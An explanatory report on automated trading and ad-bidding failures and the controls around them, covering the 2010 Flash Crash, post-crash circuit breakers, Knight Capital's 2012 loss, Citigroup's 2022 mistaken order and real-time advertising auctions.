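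Over the four days, the intermediaries' combined net holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts. The high-frequency traders held about 4,000 at most, and the market makers no more than 1,500. Both groups could trade hundreds of thousands of contracts in a day because they resold each one quickly, but they could not hold the 75,000 contracts being sold until long-term investors arrived. The arbitrageurs bought most of the excess, which they could hold because they were offsetting it by selling shares.

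The researchers then tested whether the intermediaries changed their behaviour in the crash. Let y be a group's net holdings, Δy the change in them during one second and Δp the change in price. For the three ordinary days they estimated

**Δy(t) = α + φ·Δy(t−1) + δ·y(t−1) + Σ βᵢ·Δp(t−i) + ε(t)**

where i runs from 0 to 20 seconds and ε is the part left unexplained. The β coefficients measure how holdings move with current and recent prices, and δ measures how quickly a group gets rid of what it holds. They then added 6 May, with a second set of coefficients for the period when prices were falling. If behaviour had stayed the same, these extra coefficients should be close to zero.

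For the high-frequency traders, all but one of the extra price coefficients were statistically indistinguishable from zero. Some did change during the recovery, but a joint test found no significant change overall. For the market makers, the relationship clearly shifted. The fall lasted only about 800 seconds, so the test could have missed a small change in the high-frequency traders' behavior, although that was enough time to detect a change in the market makers' behavior.

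The high-frequency traders normally bought just before the price rose and sold just before it fell, which fits latency arbitrage. The market can absorb this on an ordinary day. On 6 May, shortly before the pause, they sold about 2,000 contracts aggressively, meaning they accepted the prices buyers were already offering. That was nearly twice the number of contracts buyers were still bidding for at 2:45:28, and prices fell sharply at the same time. Programs that follow their usual rules can therefore worsen a crash, and a supervisor checking whether they were behaving normally would have found nothing wrong.

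### The dispute over the cause

CME Group objected to the staff report's focus on the fund company. The company's 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume of 5.7 million. In the three and a half minutes before the low, when prices fell most steeply, the company made less than 5% of all sales. It sold more than half of its contracts while prices were rising.

The regulators' figures are consistent with the last point. The program sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause and the other 40,000 during the recovery. It sold roughly twice as fast after the low, when buyers had returned, yet prices rose. The order was therefore not enough to cause a crash under all market conditions.

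The comparison with total volume is less convincing because so much of that volume was intermediaries trading with each other. Kirilenko and colleagues also found that, while prices fell, investors who were selling off positions sold 33,944 more contracts, net, than investors who were building positions bought. The fund company's 35,000 contracts were enough to account for the whole gap. Without its order, other investors might have bought or sold different amounts, but on this measure the order was very large.

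The 5% figure may also result from how the program set its selling rate. It aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's volume, so when volume doubled from one minute to the next, it would sell only 4.5% of the current minute's. The program could therefore have had a low share of trading even while it was selling faster, because other trading was increasing more quickly.

Researchers disagree about how the program placed its orders. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the program never submitted orders that would trade immediately and instead waited for buyers. Menkveld and Yueshen, whose work Kirilenko and colleagues summarise, found that half of the program's orders were market orders, which trade at once at the best available price. They also argued that the normal link between the E-mini and the fund tracking the S&P 500 may have broken during the crash. If so, arbitrageurs were no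 longer spreading the selling pressure across both markets by buying cheap futures and selling the fund, as they usually would.

In 2015 American prosecutors and the CFTC also blamed Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London who worked alone. He used software to place large sell orders that he meant to cancel, a practice called spoofing, to make others think prices were about to fall. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Consent Order of Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2016), Sarao clicked a button to start the program, which placed four to six large sell orders slightly above the best price. Whenever the market moved, the program shifted them all within about half a second so that nobody could buy from them.

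On 6 May the program ran for more than four hours, according to court findings reported by Hedgeweek. Its orders were worth between $170 million and $200 million and made up 20% to 29% of all offers to sell in the order book. Sarao made about $879,000 that day, according to an account in the AI Incident Database. The CFTC (2015) alleged that his orders added to an extreme imbalance in the order book, which contributed to the conditions behind the crash. In a settlement announced by the CFTC (2016), Sarao admitted manipulating the E-mini price on at least 12 days, including 6 May.

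It is much easier to establish that Sarao manipulated the price than that he caused the crash. His program cancelled its orders at 2:40 p.m., more than five minutes before the low, so they were gone during the steepest part of the fall. Over the years covered by the court's order, the E-mini fell by an average of slightly more than a quarter of an index point while the program was active. On 6 May it fell by almost 88 points from its high after 2 p.m. The effect may have been bigger than usual in a nervous market, but Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin considered it "highly unlikely" that his orders could have caused the crash. In their study, summarised in FindKnowDo's *Academics Deconstruct the Flash Crash of 2010*, they blamed market conditions and a large sell order executed in a disruptive way.

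After Sarao's arrest, CME Group (2015) repeated that the futures market had not caused the crash. The exchange has an interest in this conclusion, just as regulators had an interest in a successful prosecution. The best-supported explanation is that the large order entered a market already short of buyers. Chilton (2010), then a CFTC commissioner, took a similar view in *Crash Cart*, writing that there was "no one culprit".

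### The five-second pause

The pause at 2:45:28 came from a CME safeguard called Stop Logic, which is designed to interrupt chains of stop orders. A stop order is an instruction to sell automatically if the price falls to a certain level. Investors use stop orders to limit their losses, but each one adds a sale when the price is already falling, which can trigger the next.

Donohue described the chain of stop orders on 6 May. One second before the pause, the E-mini was trading just under 1,070 points. Several sellers pushed it down to 1,062, which triggered a stop order for 150 contracts. That order took the price to 1,060.25 and triggered others, which took it to 1,059. There, a second stop order for 150 contracts took the price to 1,056, which would have triggered still more. The price had fallen six points from 1,062, the most that Stop Logic allowed, so the software stopped matching orders.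 The six-point fall took about five milliseconds and involved only about 400 contracts.

For the next five seconds, no trades took place. Traders could change or cancel existing orders, but they could enter new ones only at a stated price. The exchange then restarted trading with a single-price auction, as it does at the start of each day.

Suppose a seller has 400 contracts, and buyers are bidding 1,056 points for 100 of them and 1,050 for the other 300. In continuous trading, the sale uses up both bids and the price drops to 1,050 within milliseconds. If trading pauses first, new buyers have time to arrive, even though the software is just as fast. If they bid 1,056 for another 300 contracts, the auction can fill the whole order at 1,056.

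The E-mini reopened at 1,056.75 and rose more than 40 points in three minutes. Donohue credited the pause with this recovery. The timing supports him, and so does the contrast with individual shares, which had no such pause across all exchanges and kept falling. But shares also had fewer buyers to begin with, and nobody can observe what the E-mini would have done without the pause. There is stronger evidence that the pause interrupted the chain of stop orders than that it caused the whole rally.

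Five seconds is about 20 times as long as a simple human reaction. A trader who was already watching could have cancelled an order in that time, but could not have found out why the market had fallen. The new buy orders probably came mostly from software, and Donohue argued that a pause can be this short because trading is so automated.

### When firms paused on their own

Many trading firms had their own automatic pauses, which stopped their software when prices moved too far so that traders and risk managers could assess the situation before trading again. On 6 May these pauses worked as intended, but in the stock market they helped make a sharp fall so severe that some shares traded at a penny.

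According to the staff report, people at these firms had to decide quickly whether the prices were real, whether their data feeds were faulty and whether the exchanges might later cancel their trades. Some widened their bid-ask spreads or offered smaller trades, and many left the market completely. Others went back to trading by hand, but volume had risen almost tenfold and they could not keep up, so they concentrated on a few securities.

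Each firm that withdrew had a sensible reason to do so. If it kept buying and prices fell another 10%, it would bear the loss, while most of the benefit of a steadier market would go to others. But the exchanges stayed open while each firm's staff thought, and sell orders kept arriving as the number of buyers shrank. CME's pause, by contrast, had stopped both buying and selling, so buyers who needed a few seconds to think missed no trading.

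The New York Stock Exchange had a mechanism for slowing trading in a single share, but it did not bind other exchanges. It took effect for Accenture at 2:46:10, less than two minutes before the trade at a penny. For Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company, it took effect at 2:45:52, and the share kept falling until 2:47:15. Donohue thought orders had moved to other exchanges with fewer buyers and no comparable protection. He was defending his own market by faulting another, but the times he gave fit his explanation.

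Many of the worst trades came from ordinary investors' stop orders. The exchanges later cancelled trades at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. An investor who sold a $40 share for $15 therefore had the trade reversed, while one who sold for $20 was left with the loss. The cancellation rule also gave firms a reason to stay away during the crash, because if a firm bought at a very low price and then sold at a higher one, the exchanges might cancel only the purchase.

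### Circuit breakers since 2010

American markets already had circuit breakers in 2010. Exchanges introduced them after the crash of 1987 and later set them to respond to falls of 10%, 20% and 30% in the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies. On 6 May the Dow fell by just under 10%, but by that time of day only a fall of at least 20% would have stopped trading.

The market-wide rule now uses the S&P 500 and takes effect at a smaller fall. If the index drops 7% below the previous day's close, all American stock exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes, and they stop again at 13%. Neither trigger applies after 3:25 p.m., but a 20% fall ends trading for the day at any hour. At its lowest on 6 May 2010, the index was down about 8.6%, so the present rule would have halted the market. The 7% trigger stopped trading on four days in March 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic spread.

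To protect individual stocks as well, the SEC approved a rule in June 2010 that paused trading for five minutes in any S&P 500 stock whose price moved by 10% or more within five minutes. The rule applied to all exchanges, which closed the gap Donohue had described. But the pause began only after a trade at the extreme price, so one mistaken trade at a penny could stop trading in a healthy company's stock.

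Limit up-limit down, which exchanges began to introduce in 2013, prevents the extreme trade itself. Software keeps calculating a reference price, based on the average over the last five minutes, and sets a band around it. For most large companies the band is 5% in each direction, and for most smaller ones it is 10%. With a reference price R and a band of width b, trades can take place only between

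**R·(1 − b) and R·(1 + b)**

With a reference price of $40 and a band of 5%, a share can trade between $38 and $42. If the lowest asking price drops to $38, the share enters a limit state for up to 15 seconds. Trading continues normally if buyers take all the shares offered at that price or the sellers cancel. Otherwise the share's main exchange pauses trading everywhere for five minutes, then reopens it with an auction. The share can still lose much more than 5% over an afternoon, because the reference price moves with it, but it cannot drop from $40 to a penny in one step.

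The first severe test came on 24 August 2015, when worries about China's economy pushed American shares down sharply at the opening. The S&P 500 fell just over 5%, not enough to trigger a market-wide halt, but limit up-limit down paused trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds. Many were exchange-traded funds, which hold shares and normally trade close to the value of those shares. Some of these funds briefly fell more than 30%, while the shares they held fell far less.

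A market maker that buys such a fund usually protects itself by selling the shares the fund holds, or a related fund. That morning some of those shares had not started trading and others were paused, so market makers could neither calculate the fund's value with confidence nor protect themselves. Many therefore bought less or stopped buying, and the funds fell further and triggered more pauses. In June 2010 Donohue had warned regulators that halts in single shares could distort the value of an index and make market makers less willing to trade the products based on it.

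The rules changed again after 2015. Under the 2010 version, other exchanges could restart trading in a share if its main exchange had not done so within ten minutes. Now they must wait for the main exchange's auction, which can take longer and allow a wider range of prices if there are still too many sellers. The SEC made limit up-limit down permanent in 2019 and the market-wide rule permanent in 2022.

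These pauses last five minutes, compared with five seconds at the CME, which gives people a realistic chance to make a decision. In that time a trader can read the news about one company, call a colleague and set a new price limit for the firm's software. On a morning like 24 August 2015, however, a trader responsible for 200 funds that all paused at once would have a second and a half for each.

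## Knight Capital's loss of 1 August 2012

On 1 August 2012, a fault in Knight Capital's trading software cost the firm more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares, for itself and for its customers. The fullest account is the SEC's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which settled the case against the firm without Knight admitting or denying the findings.

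The controls that mattered at Knight were inside the firm and could have stopped a bad order before it reached the market, unlike the circuit breakers introduced after the Flash Crash.

### How 212 orders became 4 million trades

The fault was in SMARS, the software that sent Knight's orders to exchanges. SMARS split a customer's order, known as a parent order, into smaller child orders. For a customer who wanted 1,000 shares, it might send ten orders for 100 shares each. It had to count the shares it had bought and stop at 1,000.

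An old function called Power Peg included a counter of this kind. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to an earlier point in the SMARS code, and nobody tested whether Power Peg still worked. Without the counter, Power Peg would keep sending orders after it had bought everything the customer wanted. The defect did no harm for seven years because no orders went through Power Peg.

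The New York Stock Exchange planned to start a new programme for small investors' orders on 1 August 2012. For this programme, Knight wrote code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag, a yes-or-no marker, that had once switched Power Peg on. A "yes" sent the order into the exchange's programme if the server had the new code, but still started Power Peg if it did not.

Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. On 1 August seven servers handled the orders correctly, while the eighth kept sending child orders. Another part of Knight's system had recorded the customers' orders as complete but did not pass this information to SMARS.

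SMARS turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, about 19,000 trades per order and about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. In the other 74, it had sold $3.15 billion of shares that it did not own and would have to buy back. The pace of trading came entirely from Knight's own software, not from pressure by rivals.

The trades also moved market prices. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading and the price moved by more than 10%. Some investors got worse prices than they would have otherwise, and others got better ones.

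### What Knight's staff did

Staff had a chance to find the fault before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01, orders meant for early trading caused Knight's system to send 97 automated emails to a group of employees. The emails mentioned SMARS and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed them as alerts, and employees did not usually read them on arrival. Nobody acted on them before the opening or used them afterwards to diagnose the problem.

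Once trading began, senior staff noticed large positions building up. Their main monitoring tool, PMON, showed the firm's positions after each trade, but it sent no automatic alerts, so people had to spot any problem themselves. It also did not display the limits, so staff had to know them already. PMON fell behind when volume was high, so its figures were inaccurate that morning. The unwanted trades appeared in an account that held positions from several other sources, so staff could not quickly tell where they came from.

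Knight left the problem mainly to its technology team, which looked for the cause while SMARS was still trading. In one attempt to fix it, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Undoing the latest change is a reasonable first step when software suddenly misbehaves, but those servers still held Power Peg, so incoming orders now started it there too.

A kill switch, which disconnects a malfunctioning system at once, would have let the team investigate without adding to the loss. Knight had a control that automatically shut down some strategies in one trading group when their losses passed a limit. It had no such control for SMARS, and no procedure for when staff should disconnect the system.

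Disconnecting a router is expensive for a firm with so many customers, which may explain why staff hesitated. Suppose it would have cost Knight $20 million in lost business and complaints. With losses running at $10 million a minute, disconnecting was worthwhile once staff expected the fault to continue for more than two minutes. People under pressure are unlikely to work this out, so the firm needs to decide beforehand when to disconnect.

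### The limit that had to be automatic

Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $148 million a minute, or $2.5 million a second, so a slower response meant larger positions.

| Time until orders stop | Unwanted positions | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | $2.5 million | $170,000 |
| 1 minute | $148 million | $10 million |
| 5 minutes | $739 million | $51 million |
| 45 minutes | $6.65 billion | $460 million |

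The true figures for the first few minutes were probably lower, because the fault later spread to more servers and heavier trading pushes prices further. But Knight could have lost millions of dollars even if a supervisor had understood the problem within a minute.

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that collected the trades. At the average rate, the account would have passed this limit in less than a second. But Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order, so it worked only if a person noticed the breach and acted on it.

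The SEC described two kinds of automatic check that could have worked. One compares the orders leaving the router with those that entered it. Let Q be the number of shares the customer wants, F the number already traded and O the number in child orders that are still waiting. The software should send another child order of x shares only if

**F + O + x ≤ Q**

If a customer wants 1,000 shares, and SMARS has bought 900 and has an order for another 100 waiting, this check blocks any further order. It would have kept each of the 212 customer orders to the size requested.

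The other check limits the whole firm's exposure, meaning its existing positions plus whatever its waiting orders could add. The software blocks any order that would push the total past a pre-set amount. This check is cruder and would have let some unwanted trades through, but it works even against a fault nobody has foreseen. Knight had position limits for some trading groups, but they did not count waiting orders, and it had no firm-wide limit that could stop trading automatically.

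Someone still has to set the limit. A low limit produces false positives on a busy day, while a high one lets a fault run longer. The choice requires judgement but doesn't have to be made quickly, and a firm can review it whenever its business changes.

### The check that faced no race

No one could have approved each child order at 1,500 trades a second, but someone could easily have approved the software update. The installation began five days before the new programme opened, and a second technician needed only to confirm that all eight servers had the same code. According to the SEC, a written procedure requiring "a simple double-check" could have revealed the missed server and averted the loss.

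Suppose a second technician's check costs $200 and has an 80% chance of catching a missed server. That chance of averting a $460 million loss is worth $368 million, so the check pays for itself if as few as one update in 1.8 million would otherwise cause such a loss. Knight would also have lost little by waiting for the check, since even if the technician had found the problem on the morning of 1 August, the firm could have joined the exchange's programme a day late.

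Comparing eight servers is a narrow task with a clear answer, so this double-check is less likely to turn into a formality than code review, which often becomes one when volume rises. Software could also do the comparison as well as a person. Other groups at Knight already had written procedures for installing code, but the SMARS team did not.

Knight also had a strong financial reason to take more care, since it bore the $460 million loss itself. Its managers seem not to have considered that SMARS could fail. When the compliance department assessed the firm's controls in 2011, it mostly listed the existing ones and confirmed that they worked as intended. That October, a trading desk mistakenly used data from a weekend test to generate live prices, which cost Knight nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system and added a checklist item, but did not ask whether its other systems could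 send bad orders.

### The market access rule

The SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, already required Knight to have automatic limits. The SEC adopted the rule in November 2010, and most of it applied from July 2011. It covers brokers that can trade directly on an exchange, whether for themselves or for customers.

Before the SEC's market access rule, some brokers let customers send orders straight to exchanges under the broker's name without any checks, a practice called naked access. Customers liked direct routes partly because they were faster. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) explains why checking trades afterwards was not enough. A faulty program might send 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If staff took two minutes to notice, it would have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

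The rule therefore requires controls that act before an order leaves the firm. They must be reasonably designed to block orders that would put a customer or the firm over a pre-set credit or capital limit. They must also block orders that look like mistakes because the price or size is implausible or because they seem to repeat earlier orders. Other controls must keep unauthorised people off the system and stop orders that would break trading rules. With limited exceptions, the broker itself must control all of these.

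Some firms wanted exchanges to run the checks instead, which would have treated all orders on an exchange alike. The SEC allowed exchanges to add their own checks but kept brokers responsible. Because the rule applies to every broker, a firm can no longer gain a few microseconds by skipping the checks, but it can still try to run them faster than its rivals do.

The SEC lets each firm set its own limits, because a broker serving small investors needs different ones from a high-frequency trader. The firm reviews its limits at least once a year, and its chief executive certifies that they comply. *Market Access Rule*, guidance from FINRA, the industry body that oversees American brokers, says firms should support this certification with periodic tests of the controls.

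The certificate is also an approval step, and it failed at Knight even though the firm had months to prepare for it. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate that said only that the firm had "processes" for complying with the rule. The SEC concluded that this was a drafting error the chief executive had not noticed. Eight senior employees had signed a report with a similar error, and all of them believed that Knight complied.

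Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first case under the rule (SEC, 2013). The penalty was less than 3% of what the firm had already lost.

The market access rule's main requirements have not changed since. In June 2026 the SEC proposed abolishing Rule 611, which is meant to stop trades at worse prices than another exchange is displaying. The market access rule exempts brokers from most of its checks when they forward an exchange's orders elsewhere to comply with Rule 611, because another broker has just checked those orders. The SEC's *The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS* (2026) therefore lists the market access rule among those that would need amending.

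The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation NMS Requirements* (2026), also treats this as a conforming amendment, which would leave the duty to check orders in place. *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges* (Gayed, 2026) reported in October that a senior SEC official expected Rule 611 to end in the first quarter of 2027.

### Citigroup's mistaken order of 2 May 2022

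Nobody at Knight approved the bad orders, but ten years later a trader at Citigroup's securities firm in London approved a mistaken order twice. Two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), investigated the Citigroup case.

According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset the risk of a client's trade. The order screen had one box for the value in dollars and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units box. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the order came to $444 billion across 349 stocks.

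The trader checked the total in a field that depended on an outside data feed, but the feed was down. The software used a price of −1 instead and displayed −58,000,000, which looked right to someone expecting 58 million. Other fields on the screen showed the true value.

At 8:56 a.m. a pop-up appeared with 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) says 65 of them concerned hard blocks, which a trader cannot override. The rest concerned soft blocks, which a trader can dismiss. The trader clicked "Override soft warnings" without reading the full list. Another pop-up then showed that the remaining orders were worth about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

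Automatic controls removed most of the order both before and after this approval.

| Stage | Stocks | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Order as entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Cancelled by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected by the trading system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after selling began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order at 9:10. The total was this low partly because the trader had chosen a program that spreads sales over the rest of the day. Knight's software had no such schedule, and it built up unwanted positions worth more than four times that amount in about three times as long.

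Citigroup lost $48 million. An index of European shares fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the order starting, so investors who sold then probably lost money too. The regulators fined the firm a total of £61.6 million, more than it had lost on the trades.

Two teams were supposed to catch such errors as they happened. One was on leave, and the colleagues covering for it did not pass on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. Those colleagues phoned other trading desks and read the news to find out why the market was falling, without realising that their own firm was selling. The other team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

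The trader found the mistake at 9:07 while checking a junior colleague's work on another screen. Cancelling the order then took several attempts and more than three minutes. Citigroup had a person approving the order and two teams supervising it, but the sale ended only because the trader happened to notice the mistake.

### Why approval by pop-up failed

The program was going to sell the shares over several hours, so the trader was not competing on speed, and a few minutes of checking would have made little difference. But orders were already reaching the trading system 40 seconds after 8:56, so the trader spent at most 40 seconds on both pop-ups. Reading all 711 warnings in that time would have required a pace of about 18 a second.

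Citigroup's traders had learned to expect harmless warnings. In November 2020 another trader on the same desk closed a pop-up that warned of a real fault, and explained that problems with market data often caused such pop-ups. Suppose a desk sees 2,000 pop-ups a year and two of them point to serious mistakes. A trader who overrides every one is right 99.9% of the time but misses both mistakes. The testers in Anthropic's experiment developed a similar habit.

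The FCA criticised the pop-up's design, and a shorter list with the largest problem at the top would surely have helped. The most useful warning, for any order worth more than $100 million in total, was at the bottom of the list, and because of the missing data it showed only that the software could not find the total. But better design may not be enough, because the trader also approved the final confirmation, which was short and gave a total more than 3,000 times what the trader intended. By then the trader had already checked what looked like the right number and probably expected another formality.

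A hard block on the order's total value would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, and at the time of the London error it was set at $4 billion. That limit was almost 70 times the sale the trader intended, so it would rarely interfere with ordinary business, but it was less than a hundredth of the order as entered. The London desk had no such block. Its $2 billion hard limit applied to each stock separately, so it let through many orders that were individually below the limit.

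A hard block also changes who makes the decision. A trader who sees a soft warning is asked to check an order they have just entered. To get past a hard block, the trader has to change the order or persuade someone else, who did not enter it, to raise the limit. This takes longer, but the delay would seldom matter on a desk that rarely needs to sell $4 billion at once.

Citigroup's auditors had pointed out in August 2020 that managers were not monitoring how traders used overrides. A firm that monitored them could see which warnings traders always dismiss, then remove the useless ones and turn the most important into hard blocks.

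An approval step can also slow down a kill switch. In May 2021 a software bug at the same Citigroup firm disabled a control against duplicate orders, and the system began sending about 600 orders a second for one stock. Staff received no alerts because the disabled control would have produced them. The exchange spotted the problem at 2:27 p.m. Citigroup's technical staff asked the trading desk for permission before cancelling the order, and the flow had stopped by 2:45. At that rate, the system would have sent about 650,000 more orders in those 18 minutes. Some of that time presumably went on finding the fault, but a firm can avoid the rest of the delay by authorising technical staff in advance to stop a runaway program.

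Automatic limits also need human attention, though at a slower pace. One of Citigroup's controls suspended trading in a stock if its price moved too far after the order arrived. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, staff raised the threshold from 5% to 15%. Nobody reviewed it again until after the mistaken order, during which the control suspended trading in only eight of the 284 stocks. Citigroup returned the threshold to 5% four days after the order. The following week, it gave the London desk a $4 billion hard block like New York's.

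## Real-time bidding for online advertisements

Real-time bidding is the automatic auction of advertising space on websites and in apps, one view at a time, just before the ad appears. IAB Tech Lab's *OpenRTB API Specification Version 2.5* (2016), an industry standard for the messages between buyers' and sellers' software, defines it as bidding "while a consumer is waiting". An ad auction takes about as long as a person's reflexes, which is slow compared with high-frequency trading, but each sale is worth a fraction of a cent.

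### From page request to displayed ad

When someone opens an article on a newspaper's website, the site sends a request to an ad exchange to fill an empty ad slot while the page loads. The newspaper is the publisher, and the exchange is the company that runs the auction. The exchange simultaneously sends a bid request to many bidders, which are programs that buy space for advertisers. The bid request describes the slot and the page, and often the reader's device, location and interests. It can also list advertisers and types of product that the newspaper refuses to carry.

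Each bidder checks whether any of its advertisers wants this view, then replies with a price and an ad. The exchange discards bids that break its own rules or the newspaper's, picks the winning bid and notifies the bidder. The reader's browser then loads the ad.

Advertisers bid a price per thousand views. If a shoe company bids $3 and a bank bids $2, the shoe company wins and its ad appears. It pays 0.3 cents for the view in a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid. In a second-price auction it pays about 0.2 cents, roughly the bank's bid.

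### The time limit

A bid request can include a time limit called tmax, the number of milliseconds within which the exchange must receive the bid. According to Google's *Latency Restrictions and Peering*, the limit on its exchange is typically between 80 and 1,000 milliseconds. Magnite, another large exchange, lists 250 milliseconds for its streaming television auctions and as little as 150 for a small share of them, though these figures date from 2015 and 2019.

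The limit includes the time that messages spend travelling. If n is the network time and s the time the bidder's software needs to decide, a bid counts only if

**n + s ≤ tmax**

When the limit is 100 milliseconds and the network takes 30, the software has 70 milliseconds to decide. Google advises bidders to place their servers near its own and to aim to respond well within the limit.

Google's *Real-time Bidding* guide says its exchange excludes every late response from the auction. A $10 bid that arrives a millisecond late therefore loses to a $2 bid that arrives on time. Google also sends fewer requests to bidders that cannot consistently deliver 85% of their responses by the deadline. PubMatic, another exchange, says faster hardware cut its auction timeouts by 85% and recovered millions of dollars in ad spending.

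A bidder has to meet a hard deadline, but it doesn't have to arrive before its rivals. If the limit is 100 milliseconds, a bid that arrives after 20 has no advantage over one that arrives after 90, because the exchange compares their prices. Index Exchange, another competitor, nevertheless tells customers in *Exchange Efficiency* that "getting there first counts". Extra speed does let a bidder run a more elaborate calculation before the deadline. But it gains almost nothing from being a microsecond faster than its rivals, so it has little reason to pay for anything like the cables and microwave links that high-frequency traders use.

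A missed deadline also does little harm, because the advertiser loses one cheap view and another ad fills the slot. An overloaded bidder can therefore decline some requests. PPC Land, a trade publication, contrasts this with letting requests queue until they time out.

The exchange sets the exact time limit for bids, but it cannot be much longer than visitors are willing to wait. Even 1,000 milliseconds is too short for a person to read about the page, the ad and the visitor. Some publishers could allow more time, for instance by having an app request each ad a minute before it needs one. People still would not review the bids, because their time costs too much.

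### Checking a view costs more than buying it

At $2 per thousand views, one view costs 0.2 cents. Ten seconds of a reviewer's time at $20 an hour costs about 5.6 cents, or 28 times as much. The table makes the same comparison using American prices for January 2026 from PPC Land's *US programmatic CPMs drop 32.5% in January but grow 23.6% year-over-year*. In the table, "connected TV" means television delivered over the internet.

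| Type of ad | Price per 1,000 views | Price of one view | Ten-second review costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | $2.00 | 0.20 cents | 28 times as much |
| Display ad, Google's exchange | $1.02 | 0.10 cents | 54 times as much |
| Connected TV, average | $4.82 | 0.48 cents | 12 times as much |
| Connected TV, Google's exchange | $7.87 | 0.79 cents | 7 times as much |

January is a cheap month for advertising, but a view would have to cost $55.56 per thousand just to match the reviewer's wage.

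Human review saves money only when a bid is wrong. Suppose 10% of bids are bad, each bad bid wastes the full 0.2 cents, and a reviewer catches 80% of them. Review then prevents an average loss of 0.016 cents per bid but costs about 5.6 cents, or 350 times as much. The reviewer would also have to check bids that go on to lose, so a bidder that wins one auction in ten would pay about 56 cents in wages for each ad it displays.

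The number of bids makes human approval just as impractical. The Trade Desk, which buys ad space for advertisers, reported 20 million ad opportunities a second in its *Fourth Quarter 2025 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2026), or about 1.7 trillion a day. PubMatic (2026) processed 337 trillion in 2025, or about 0.9 trillion a day, and Index Exchange says it handles 500 billion requests a day. These figures overlap because publishers often offer the same slot through several exchanges.

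The Trade Desk would need 200 million people working at any moment to spend ten seconds on each ad opportunity it receives. At $20 an hour, they would cost $4 billion an hour, while the company's revenue is about $3 billion a year. The volume alone would therefore rule out human approval, even if every visitor were happy to wait.

### What people decide before the auction

An advertiser's staff set the campaign's budget, maximum price per view, target audience and excluded sites. The bidding software then applies these limits to each request. Publishers' staff choose which advertisers and products to block.

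Exchanges add limits of their own. Google rejects any bid above $5,000 per thousand views. Google's *Bid filtering* describes this cap as protection against bugs and misconfigurations, but it stops only extreme mistakes. If a buyer means to bid $2 and its software sends $200, the bid gets through.

Someone can also check the ad itself in advance. Google's *Real-time Bidding API* lets buyers submit ads for review and look up the result, and Google removes any bid containing an ad it has disapproved. OpenRTB leaves this review out of its real-time messages, so the review can take hours without delaying the page load.

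Reviewing the ad is affordable because one decision covers every later view. An ad that appears a million times at $2 per thousand views costs the advertiser $2,000. Ten minutes of a reviewer's time costs $3.33, less than 0.2% of that. Spending ten seconds on each view would cost more than $55,000. Reviewing the ad is also more valuable than checking one bid because it can keep a misleading ad from being shown a million times. Software can clear the obvious cases and pass the doubtful ones to a person.

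But a reviewer who sees only the ad cannot judge where it will appear. An airline's ad may be acceptable on its own but look terrible beside a report of a plane crash. Nobody knows that the two will appear together until a reader opens the page.

### Negotiated deals

Publishers and advertisers can also agree terms in advance, which is slower. In a guaranteed deal, the advertiser commits to buying a certain number of views at a fixed price, and software delivers the ads. Other deals set a minimum price or give chosen advertisers access to a private auction, so the advertisers' software still bids on each view.

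People can take weeks over these agreements because each one covers many views. A $100,000 deal at $20 per thousand views covers five million views. If two people each spend a full day on it at $60 an hour, their time costs $960, just under 1% of the deal.

Google reported that publishers' revenue from guaranteed deals on its system more than doubled in 2018. In February 2026, The Trade Desk described a shift in connected TV from guaranteed deals and traditional contracts to bidding, especially for live sport. The Trade Desk profits from this shift, and neither statement includes the share of all ad spending that goes through deals.

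Deals that people agree to can still turn out badly. The Trade Desk says roughly 90% of the deals set up on its platform never reached a useful scale, because they were badly configured, were hard to fix or performed poorly. It now sells software that forecasts how a deal will perform compared with the open market. Taking time over a deal lets people check it, but someone still has to notice that the settings are wrong.

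### Google's mistaken purchases of December 2018

On the evening of 4 December 2018, a blank yellow rectangle appeared on many websites and apps in the United States and Australia because a trainee learning to use Google's ad-buying system had submitted a live order. The Irish Times' *Google mistakenly floods internet with dummy ads* reported that nobody at Google noticed for 45 minutes, and the BBC's *Google trainee puts up dummy advert by mistake* gave about the same duration.

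The order offered more than $25 per thousand views for ad space that normally sold for $2 to $4, so it won many auctions. It ran through the account of The Iconic, an Australian fashion retailer. Google said the retailer was not responsible.

The cost is less certain than the duration. AdExchanger's *Multimillion-Dollar Oops!* confirmed at least $1.6 million in spending, and its sources estimated that the total may have exceeded $10 million. At $25 per thousand views, $1.6 million buys 64 million, which would normally cost $128,000 to $256,000. Some publishers and exchanges each saw more than $100,000 in spending. Mediavine, which manages ads for publishers, recorded an 840% rise in hourly ad spending.

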